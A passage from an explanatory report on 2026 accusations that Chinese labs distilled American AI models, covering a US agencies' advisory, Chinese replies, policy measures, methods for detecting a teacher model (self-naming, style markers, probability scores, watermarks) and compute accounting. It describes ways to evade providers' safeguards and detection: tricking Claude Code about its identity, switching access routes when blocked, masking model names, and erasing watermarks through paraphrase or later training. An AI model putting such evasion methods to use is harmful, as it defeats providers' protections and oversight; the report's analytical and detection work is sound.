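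Kratsios made a weaker claim than the one Xian joked about. Nobody could pretrain a model like K3 in 15 days, or in 37, but a lab can add a rival's answers to supervised fine-tuning near the end of development. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba campaign, a lab could have collected about 1.9 million exchanges in three days in June, roughly as many as Lambert's token estimates imply for a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's. The rest of the work would have had to fit into about five weeks, which is possible but leaves little time for Fable to have influenced more than K3's final stages.

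The short interval does not rule out a broader charge, that Moonshot trained K3 on older Claude models, which had been available for much longer. Anthropic's February count of 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges covered a period before Fable existed. If Moonshot did train K3 on answers from those older models, the officials may have named the most famous model, which was also the one for which their claim was hardest to believe.

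Beijing used the same argument about timing. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued on 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce cited the "extremely short interval" between the Chinese and American releases. The spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property could face sanctions.

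Some American companies also objected. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with taking data without authorisation. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction, not sweeping restrictions. They had their own interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, and Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for download. Microsoft signed even though its own security researchers had reported suspicious data collection from OpenAI in 2024.

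### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI gave the American government's most detailed public account of the practice, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. The accusations against four of the companies other than DeepSeek were as follows.

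| Company | Period | American models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families | Kimi K2 and K3, including software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models, including software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 model, including reasoning and software engineering |
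| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Step 4 model's coding and agentic work |

The agencies also wrote that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They repeated the charge about Fable against Moonshot, describing the data only as "significant", and added that Moonshot had trained K2 on data from GPT-4o. The passage on Alibaba concerns late 2025, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's count for the following spring.

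The advisory is easier to test than the April memo because it is more specific, and some of its details look careless. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is Google's nickname for the same model. An image generator is also an odd source of training data for software engineering or mathematics, the skills the agencies say Moonshot wanted. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model, so Moonshot could train on its answers without an OpenAI account. MiniMax's list has a date problem like the one in DeepSeek's. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so answers from Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only a later version of M2.

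The agencies also do not clearly distinguish using a model from copying it. They report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse MiniMax's own software, and that it tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Both probably broke Anthropic's rules, but neither is distillation unless MiniMax then trained a model on the results.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' development of models "but the critical core of it". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because scale shows how much a company collected, not how much its models depended on it. A lab might send millions of requests and discard most of the answers, or use them only to improve coding in the last weeks of training. To support the claim, the agencies would need to know what went into the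 models' training data, or how the models would have performed without distillation.

Before the advisory, Just Security, which has called for the government to punish the labs, acknowledged that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any one of them. The advisory's company lists add detail about which models the labs used, but not about how much the labs relied on them.

The agencies were careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly stressed that this did not say the government directed the campaigns. Awareness was also a modest claim by September, because Chinese officials had known of the accusations since the State Department reportedly sent its formal message to Beijing in April.

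The agencies advised AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. These measures may also have limited effect, since the agencies themselves write that copiers test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's experiments, altering half of the training answers hardly hurt the student models.

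None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported that an embassy spokesman called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and that the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the Foreign Ministry's reply did not dispute the allegations against any individual company, the description of how the requests travelled, or the claim that teams had shared subscriptions. The companies' silence proves little, because a company with a good answer might still prefer not to argue in public with foreign intelligence agencies, especially while its government is doing so.

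### What Chinese documents show

The most useful evidence from outside the accusing companies and agencies is Reuters's review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which AsiaOne carried in November 2026. It includes several papers discussed earlier, among them the Shanghai experiment with OpenAI's o1. The documents describe an ordinary industrial practice in which researchers get American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies sell software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller models.

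This evidence is stronger than the accusers' counts in one respect, because the copiers wrote it themselves and had no reason to invent it. It shows, without OpenAI's logs, that Alibaba's researchers trained small Qwen models on GPT-4's answers. Reuters's earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic had warned in February that copied abilities could reach the Chinese military through distilled models, but these researchers had used the American models' outputs directly.

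The 300 documents that reporters selected are enough to show that the practice is widespread, but not what proportion of Chinese developers do it or how much they gain. A paper that names GPT-4o as the source of its examples doesn't show how the researchers got access to the model, or whether a company later used the examples in a product. Labs that copy covertly are also unlikely to publish papers about it. The experiments that Reuters describes in detail mostly involve small or specialised models, not the flagship models that worry US officials.

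Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Reuters also reported that, at talks in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing concrete.

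An American official told Reuters that Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Copying outside China

American researchers were training on closed models' answers well before DeepSeek became famous, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca in 2023. Google has also reported extraction attempts by companies and researchers worldwide, and OpenAI has mentioned activity from Russia, which suggests that the practice extends well beyond China. The accusations concentrate on Chinese labs partly because they are the strongest competitors with the least compute, and partly because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer them access.

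According to reports in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs. If accurate, that would be an example of one leading American lab copying another. But the reports need checking against the transcript, because using a rival's model to test or grade one's own is different from training on its answers.

American companies do use Chinese models with permission. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, and it needed no account with Moonshot to do so because Moonshot had published the weights. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in March that it had built its Composer 2 agent on Kimi K2.5 itself, according to Fortune (2026).

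These cases partly support the Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard, since American companies also save work by building on rivals' models. They don't answer the complaint about access, because Moonshot chose to give its model away under a licence, while Anthropic had refused to sell Claude to Moonshot.

### Bills, sanctions and lawsuits

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to identify those who had carried out extraction attacks, and would publish a list of them. Officials would then decide by majority vote whether to put those companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.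 The president could also freeze the companies' property.

Just Security argues that this discretion is useful because the government could hold back sanctions in return for a change in behaviour. After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. When the agencies published their advisory in September, Bloomberg wrote that lawmakers were still considering such measures. Industry groups had objected to the burden on American cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to the listed labs.

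Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. American companies also limit what they share with each other about the copiers because they fear breaking antitrust law. In June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported. Bessent warned of sanctions in July.

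The government has been slower to impose penalties, partly for diplomatic reasons. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on the trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although a committee of government agencies had judged the company a security risk. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Alibaba is challenging the designation. Freifeld did not attribute the Pentagon's decision to distillation. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the April plan would frighten the Chinese labs.

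The accusers have mostly gone to politicians rather than to court. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies preferred lobbying to civil lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would also require the accuser to show its evidence, and could let the defendant demand the accuser's records. American AI companies also have reason to be cautious because authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

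## Signs of a teacher in a finished model

Outsiders can't see the logs and training data behind these accusations, but anyone can question a finished model. Researchers have looked for traces of a teacher in several ways, from asking a model its name to checking its word choices for a secret statistical mark.

### Asking a model its name

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study posted on LessWrong, reports asking Kimi K3 to identify itself ten times on 17 July 2026, the day after its release. With no other instructions, K3 said it was Kimi six times and Claude four times. A user quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the rate of Claude answers at one in ten. The most repeated figure, about 15%, seems to come from a study by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, though ignacyr (2026) gives it without a source in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*.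 Greenblatt also asked a Qwen model and a GPT model 48 times each, and neither ever claimed to be Claude. If he asked K3 as often, 15% is about seven answers, and most of K3's false claims came in reply to one wording of the question.

Other models give the wrong name fairly often. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models, each sent 56 requests in English and Chinese. A keyword search of their answers and visible reasoning found 38 that identified themselves as another company's model at least once (36 in the post's introduction). The highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5, 27% for StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and 23% for Mercury 2, from the American company Inception. Three of those four come from companies that the American agencies accuse of distillation, which fits the accusations. The rates are rough, because a keyword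 search can also count a model that only mentions a rival's name.

In the survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentified itself when asked in Chinese, saying on one prompt that it was ChatGPT and on another that it was DeepSeek. Claude is more likely to have learned from web text which assistant usually speaks Chinese than to have been trained by Anthropic on DeepSeek's answers. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* similarly notes that Chinese text written by a language model is much more likely to be DeepSeek's. Similar accidental exposure could explain some of K3's answers.

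A more specific clue is K3's knowledge of Claude's technical names. When Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's reply and let it continue, K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which the real Claude models never give for themselves. These identifiers would appear in records of API traffic, so Moonshot may have trained on labelled logs. But they also appear in code that programmers publish, so K3 could have learned them from the web. Moonshot's own training may also be why K3 calls itself Claude rather than ChatGPT. In Greenblatt's tests, when K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company it must not claim as its creator, that company was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic.

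A lab can easily defeat the name test by replacing "Claude" with its own model's name before training, or by adding a line to the hidden instructions that its servers send with each request. When the LessWrong researchers repeated their test on 20 July, K3 gave its own name ten times out of ten and never claimed to be Claude in 40 further attempts. If K3 claimed to be Claude 15% of the time, a run of 40 attempts without that claim would happen about once in 670 tries. The researchers suspect that Moonshot fixed the problem on its servers, which would leave the model itself unchanged.

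### Word choice and style

Some models have verbal habits that a student could pick up. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a few of them in 200 answers to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 used headings like "Step 1" in every answer, about seven in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, wrote "I've got this problem" in about a sixth.

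The LessWrong study looked for Claude's habits in K3, using scenarios that rewarded the model for lying. The figures are the percentages of answers containing each marker.

| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 |
| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 |

On these style markers, K3 looks more like GPT-5.2 than like Claude, and telling it "You are Claude" hardly changed its style. The same instruction to GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, raised its use of the honesty opening from 12% to 42%. It also made GLM say "I appreciate" in 61% of answers, against 1% for Claude, so GLM seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style. The researchers picked the markers by hand and call the comparison exploratory. Other signs point towards Claude. thezvi quotes the researcher Jan Betley, who found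 that K3, like Claude, gave lower odds of the AI bubble bursting when the question concerned investing in Anthropic. Greenblatt thought K3 talked about values like Claude, but that its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models.

A more systematic method is to give the suspect and several candidate teachers the same questions and measure how similar their answers are, often by the share of short word sequences that appear in both sets. Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 small students they had trained, with four candidate teachers. The method identified the correct teacher for 9 of the 19. Those were all seven students taught by Llama 3.3, which has a conspicuous style, and two of the six taught by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It failed for all six taught by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A developer can suppress a conspicuous style by giving the teacher unusual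 instructions about how to write.

Grammar is harder to disguise than vocabulary. Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing each word of an answer with its part of speech, so that "the small dog barked" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. They then train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on short sequences of these labels from each candidate teacher's answers. The classifier picks the most likely teacher for each of the suspect model's answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that it must pick one of the candidates even if none of them was the teacher.

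Jang and colleagues tested the classifier on 12 models that various groups had made by further training DeepSeek's small R1 students. It identified R1 as the source of nine models on math questions, but of only one on questions from ordinary conversation. They also tested a version that had the option of naming no teacher, using 19 newly trained students whose true teacher they had removed from the list. It wrongly named one of the remaining candidates for 11 students on math questions and for none on conversation.

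### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If the suspect's weights are public, investigators can compute the probability it assigns to each candidate teacher's answers. The highest probability is a poor guide to the teacher, because some models write plainer text that every other model predicts easily. To correct for this, Rawat and colleagues compare the suspect with a reference model, an earlier version made before the suspected distillation, and measure how much more probable each candidate's answers have become.

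The investigator collects public questions, about 200 in the paper's tests, and gets each candidate's answers. Write $\ell_M(x,y)$ for the average penalty −log *q* per token that model *M* gives to answer *y* to question *x*, the same quantity that fine-tuning reduces. With *S* for the suspect, *R* for the reference and $T_k(x)$ for candidate *k*'s answer, the score is

$$f_k(x) = \ell_R(x, T_k(x)) - \ell_S(x, T_k(x))$$

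Suppose the suspect's penalties are 0.40 on Llama's answers and 0.60 on GPT-OSS's, and the reference's are 0.42 and 0.90. The suspect's penalty is 0.02 lower than the reference's on Llama's answers and 0.30 lower on GPT-OSS's, so GPT-OSS is the better guess for the teacher, even though the suspect's own penalty is lower on Llama's answers. The investigator averages these differences over the questions and picks the candidate with the highest average. Rawat and colleagues also tried sorting each candidate's differences and picking the candidate with the highest value at the most ranks. They report the better result of the two rules, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

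The main experiment used four models of 1.5 to 4 billion weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The researchers trained each on about 1,000 mathematics answers from each of three teachers, using two sets of questions, and kept the 19 students that improved. They tested each student on the question set not used to train it. Guessing among four candidates would be right 25% of the time.

| What the investigator compares | Taught by Llama 3.3 | Taught by Qwen3-8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
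|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Probability under the suspect alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain in probability since the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method also picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for all seven real models tested. Six were DeepSeek's own R1 students, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's text. The method still worked in the controlled experiments when the students had trained on mathematics and the test questions were about programming.

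Picking a model's teacher from a list that contains it is easier than deciding whether the model had a teacher at all. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measure the margin between the two highest average scores. They name the top-scoring candidate as the teacher only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on both sets of questions and both sets point to the same candidate. To check for false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list and tested whether the method named another candidate.

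The threshold was the method's weak point. One chosen to suit the 19 students gave the right answer in 65 of 76 controlled tests but in only 15 of 28 tests on the real models, little better than chance. With a threshold set using other students of the same teachers, the method detected 13 of the 19 and produced no false positives. It found every student of the two teachers that write out long reasoning, but only one of the seven taught by Llama. With a threshold set without any students of the teacher in question, it identified the wrong model as the teacher in 5 of the 19 cases where the true teacher was missing. An outside investigator would often have to set the threshold this way, with no examples of how training on that particular teacher affects a student's scores.

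The method has other requirements too:

- It needs the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues showed the seven real models only R1's final answers, the method identified R1 for none of them.
- It needs a suitable reference. For students that already followed instructions, a reference without that training cut the success rate with GPT-OSS as teacher from 100% to 0%.
- Unusual instructions to the teacher can mislead it. With one heavily customised prompt, it identified only two teachers out of four, or three after the researchers showed the candidates some of the student's own answers to imitate.

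The need for reasoning makes it hard to test the accusations against Chinese labs, because outsiders can compare a suspect model only with the answers and summaries that the American companies' APIs return. OpenAI could run a better test with o1's hidden traces, but it would be testing its own accusation. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

### Models with entangled ancestry

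Rawat and colleagues then tested three models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they used the preview version as the reference, and DeepSeek's R1 was clearly the strongest candidate for the teacher. The dates fit, because Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March.

The test of R1 used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidates. That fits OpenAI's accusation, but with such a distant reference, the scores reflect everything DeepSeek changed between the two models, including the web text that contained many OpenAI answers. The candidates also didn't include GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a model that had picked up ChatGPT's habits from the web might score highest on o1, ChatGPT's nearest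 relative among them.

They also tried a test specific to o1 and o3, which use unusual symbols, such as typographic bullets, far more often than other models. They stored each o1 answer twice, once with its symbols and once with every symbol spelled out as a six-character code, and compared the penalties after subtracting the reference's. For four students they had trained on o1's text, the penalty was lower on the version with symbols by 0.057 to 0.073. The largest such difference among nine models with no known link to o1 was 0.037, while R1's was 0.937.

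R1's result is nearly 13 times the highest figure for a model known to have learned from o1, so something else probably contributed, such as the difference between R1 and its old reference. OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.83 against GPT-2 XL, which is even older than R1's reference, and 0.32 against the smaller GPT-OSS model. Rawat and colleagues treat the symbols as a cue, not as sufficient evidence on their own.

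The candidates that best matched GPT-OSS were R1 and the QwQ preview, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI had trained on Chinese models. Alternatively, all three may have learned from o1 or similar models, and o1 may have ranked low because OpenAI doesn't show its reasoning. Rawat and colleagues call the result highly uncertain, partly because GPT-2 XL is a poor reference. If R1 did learn from o1, any model trained on R1's text may also carry traces of o1, and a ranking of candidates can't distinguish a direct teacher from an indirect one. Nobody yet knows, either, which model this method would identify as the teacher when one model rewrites another's solutions, as GPT-4o mini did in the Shanghai experiment.

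### Similar grammar after further training

A released model has usually been trained further since the suspected distillation, often with a long stage of reinforcement learning, and its earlier version may not be public. Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation. The method needs only text, so an investigator could also use it on a closed model through its API.

SCOUT uses the same parts of speech as the 2025 classifier but needs no training. The investigator asks the suspect and every candidate the same questions and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the answers. Each candidate's average counts form its profile. SCOUT drops the 15% of sequences that differ least between candidates, then measures the distance between each of the suspect's answers and each profile.

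Raw distances mislead because some candidates write in a generic way and are close to everybody. So SCOUT compares the suspect's distance with the distances of the other candidates. Write $\delta_i(S,T_k)$ for the suspect's distance from candidate *k*'s profile on question *i*, $\mu_i(T_k)$ for the other candidates' average distance from it on that question, and $\sigma(T_k)$ for the spread of their distances. Over *N* questions, the score is

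$$Z(S,T_k) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

The candidate with the lowest score is the likeliest teacher. If the next candidate is too close behind, SCOUT gives no answer.

SCOUT identified R1 as the source of all 12 further-trained models, on both mathematics and conversation. With only five questions, it got more than ten of the 12 right on average. Rawat's method matched SCOUT on mathematics when its reference was the Qwen model before distillation, but it got none right on one set of conversation questions and four on the other. When the reference was the R1 student, Rawat's method found at most three of the 12, because R1 had already influenced that reference.

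On 19 newly trained students, SCOUT detected 18 teachers with mathematics questions and 15 with conversation, and it made no false accusations when the true teacher was not among the candidates. When Jang and colleagues ran Rawat's method on the mathematics students, it detected 11 teachers and made three false accusations. Rawat's team had reported 13 detections and no false accusations for a similar group. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the gap between the two methods is less certain than SCOUT's score.

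The evidence on further training is narrow. All 12 models tested descend from two small R1 students, and SCOUT had to pick the teacher from a list of ten candidates. Adding close relatives of the true teacher to the list sharply reduced its accuracy. Jang and colleagues also found that more supervised fine-tuning can erase the earlier teacher's pattern to the point where the tested methods can't recover it. A lab worried about detection could end its model's training with text from another source.

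### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can make detection much more reliable by marking its model's text in advance. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, invisible to readers but measurable by whoever holds a secret key. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark from Meta that builds on an earlier method. At each position, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token *v* a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives token *v* the probability $p_v$, the software picks the token with the largest

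$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Averaged over many keys, each token still appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply, but the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the software picks the one with the higher number, so the chosen number averages two-thirds instead of a half. If one token has a probability of 99%, the average is barely above a half, so a text full of such predictable tokens is only weakly watermarked. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys so that the same question doesn't always get the same answer, and it gives more weight to positions where more than one token was likely.

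Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if a student trained on the marked text acquires a measurable preference for the tokens the watermark favors. Sander and colleagues tested this using a 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the student. The teacher wrote watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong or repetitive solutions and problems the student could already solve, then fine-tuned the student on the remaining 2,352 solutions.

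To look for the mark, the researchers fed the training solutions back to the student, recorded which token it thought most likely at each position, and computed the secret numbers for those predictions. They scored each run of preceding tokens only once per solution and removed repeated predictions across solutions, so that the student wouldn't appear marked merely because it copied its input. Over one to two million predictions, the chance of a preference this strong in an unmarked student was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The marked solutions also worked just as well as training data. The student's score on GSM8K rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, against 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked solutions.

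A watermark passed from teacher to student is far stronger evidence than a similar style, because the watermark's key belongs to one provider and the test has a known false-alarm rate. SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, was among the watermarks that passed to the student in one experiment. Google might therefore already be able to check open-weight models for Gemini's text, if it kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts.

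The test works only if the provider marked its text before the copying, so it can't show what DeepSeek did in 2024 unless OpenAI was already marking its answers then. In the experiment, every example in the student's fine-tuning data carried the mark, whereas a lab would probably mix a rival's answers with other text and then do reinforcement learning. Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed such marks. Paraphrasing the answers with another model would replace many of the marked tokens.

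### What a positive result establishes

A positive result from any of these tests shows that a model was trained at some point on text from the teacher or a close relative of it. With a watermark or a well-chosen list of candidates, the result can also show which one. It can't show how that training came about. The builders of ten of the 12 models in SCOUT's test started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's text and given away, and added no R1 answers themselves. A model fine-tuned on a public dataset of Claude's answers could give the same result as one trained on answers collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

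The size of the signal is also a poor measure of how much the student benefited. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one student every 16 training examples. Their method identified the right teacher after 32 examples for all three teachers they tried, long before the student could have learned much mathematics.

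## What a lab's compute figure leaves out

Developers count only the work done on their own chips, so the compute figure they publish for a model would be the same even if the model were shown to have learned from a rival's answers. Analysts use these figures to compare labs' efficiency, and regulators use them to decide which models fall under safety laws, so both can misjudge a model trained this way.

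### Four kinds of compute behind a model

A full account of a model trained on a rival's answers would have four entries.

| Compute spent on | Who spends it | In the usual published figure? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's final training run | The student's developer | Yes |
| Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | The student's developer | No |
| Writing the answers that the student trains on | The teacher's owner | No |
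| Training the teacher | The teacher's owner | No |

The teacher's owner pays for two of the entries, writing the answers and training the teacher, and together these make up the borrowed compute. Each answer uses chip time that could have gone to another customer's question, and an outsider can estimate how much. The teacher is trained only once, and copying its answers doesn't make it any worse, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of its training belongs to any one student.

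Labs leave their own experiments out of their compute figures whether or not they copy a rival. Copying can also reduce the compute those experiments use, because a lab that can see what a rival's model does needs to test fewer ideas itself.

### DeepSeek's two cost figures

DeepSeek published two figures that people often quote as the price of its models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at $5.576 million, and *DeepSeek-R1* puts R1's at $294,000. Neither is an amount DeepSeek paid, because both were calculated by multiplying hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

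| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
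| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1's figure covers only what DeepSeek added to a model it already had. R1 and R1-Zero both start from V3's pretrained version, so repeating the work from scratch would take about $5.9 million of chip time, of which R1's own training is only 5%. The figure also leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, which DeepSeek did on older A100 chips, and does not list the six small student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's text.

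DeepSeek states in its report that V3's compute figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are tests that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. These are the main omission, but the figure also leaves out a less obvious one, the compute used to train a teacher model. During V3's later training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from an early model in its R1 series, and the cost table has no line for training that model. DeepSeek owned both models and described the distillation openly, so this looks like ordinary bookkeeping and not concealment. A lab that distilled a rival's model and kept its accounts the same way would also leave out the compute used to train that model.

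To compare these figures with other models, it helps to convert them to FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a standard approximation for language models:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. The formula assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token, so for V3 the right number is its 37 billion active weights. With 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁴, which would mean that the chips ran at around 23% of their theoretical speed during pretraining. At the same speed, R1's 147,000 extra hours would add less than 0.2 × 10²⁴. The total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI gives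 for R1.

### The agencies' objection to $5.6 million

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. They are right that it excludes payments for data, but it covers only chip time, and DeepSeek's table makes that clear. The size of the omission depends on how many answers DeepSeek bought, and the agencies gave no number.

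DeepSeek would have had to buy a very large number of answers to add much to the total. Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet models have a list price of $15 per million output tokens, so another $5.6 million would have bought about 370 billion tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 15 to 37 million exchanges, or 100 to 250 times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. OpenAI's o1 cost four times as much per token, so the same money would have bought about 93 billion tokens, still more than twenty times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train small models on R1's outputs.

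DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books. If that is accurate, deliberately copied answers could have entered only during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which took 0.2% of V3's chip hours. Those answers could still have had a large effect on the model. But the small share of hours makes the agencies' complaint about cost weaker than a complaint about dependence would be, because a lab could buy answers for little money and still have no easy way to replace them.

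### The experiments behind the final run

The experiments that DeepSeek left out of its compute figure probably cost much more than any answers it bought. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their research compute.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
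|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies' spending totals come from their share-listing documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs. They took the FLOP for each released model from Epoch AI's database, or guessed a range where the company had disclosed too little. They then converted FLOP to dollars using assumptions about rental prices and how fully the chips were used, so the error bars are wide. MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, it falls to 12.2%, with a plausible range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

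DeepSeek isn't in the sample. If its final runs took a similar share of its spending, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to between $25 million and $58 million of research compute. The comparison is loose because Denain and Wu's percentages cover all the models a company released in a year, not one model. The percentages are also based on spending, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than in a final run, so the gap in FLOP is smaller than the gap in dollars.

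Denain and Wu also looked for signs of copying in these figures. A lab that trails the leaders can learn from them which methods work, including by training on their outputs, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of copying, fits this prediction at 22.6%. Z.ai's 12.3% does not fit, though American agencies accuse it too, and most of MiniMax's lead disappears when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair with only three companies.

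### What the answers themselves cost

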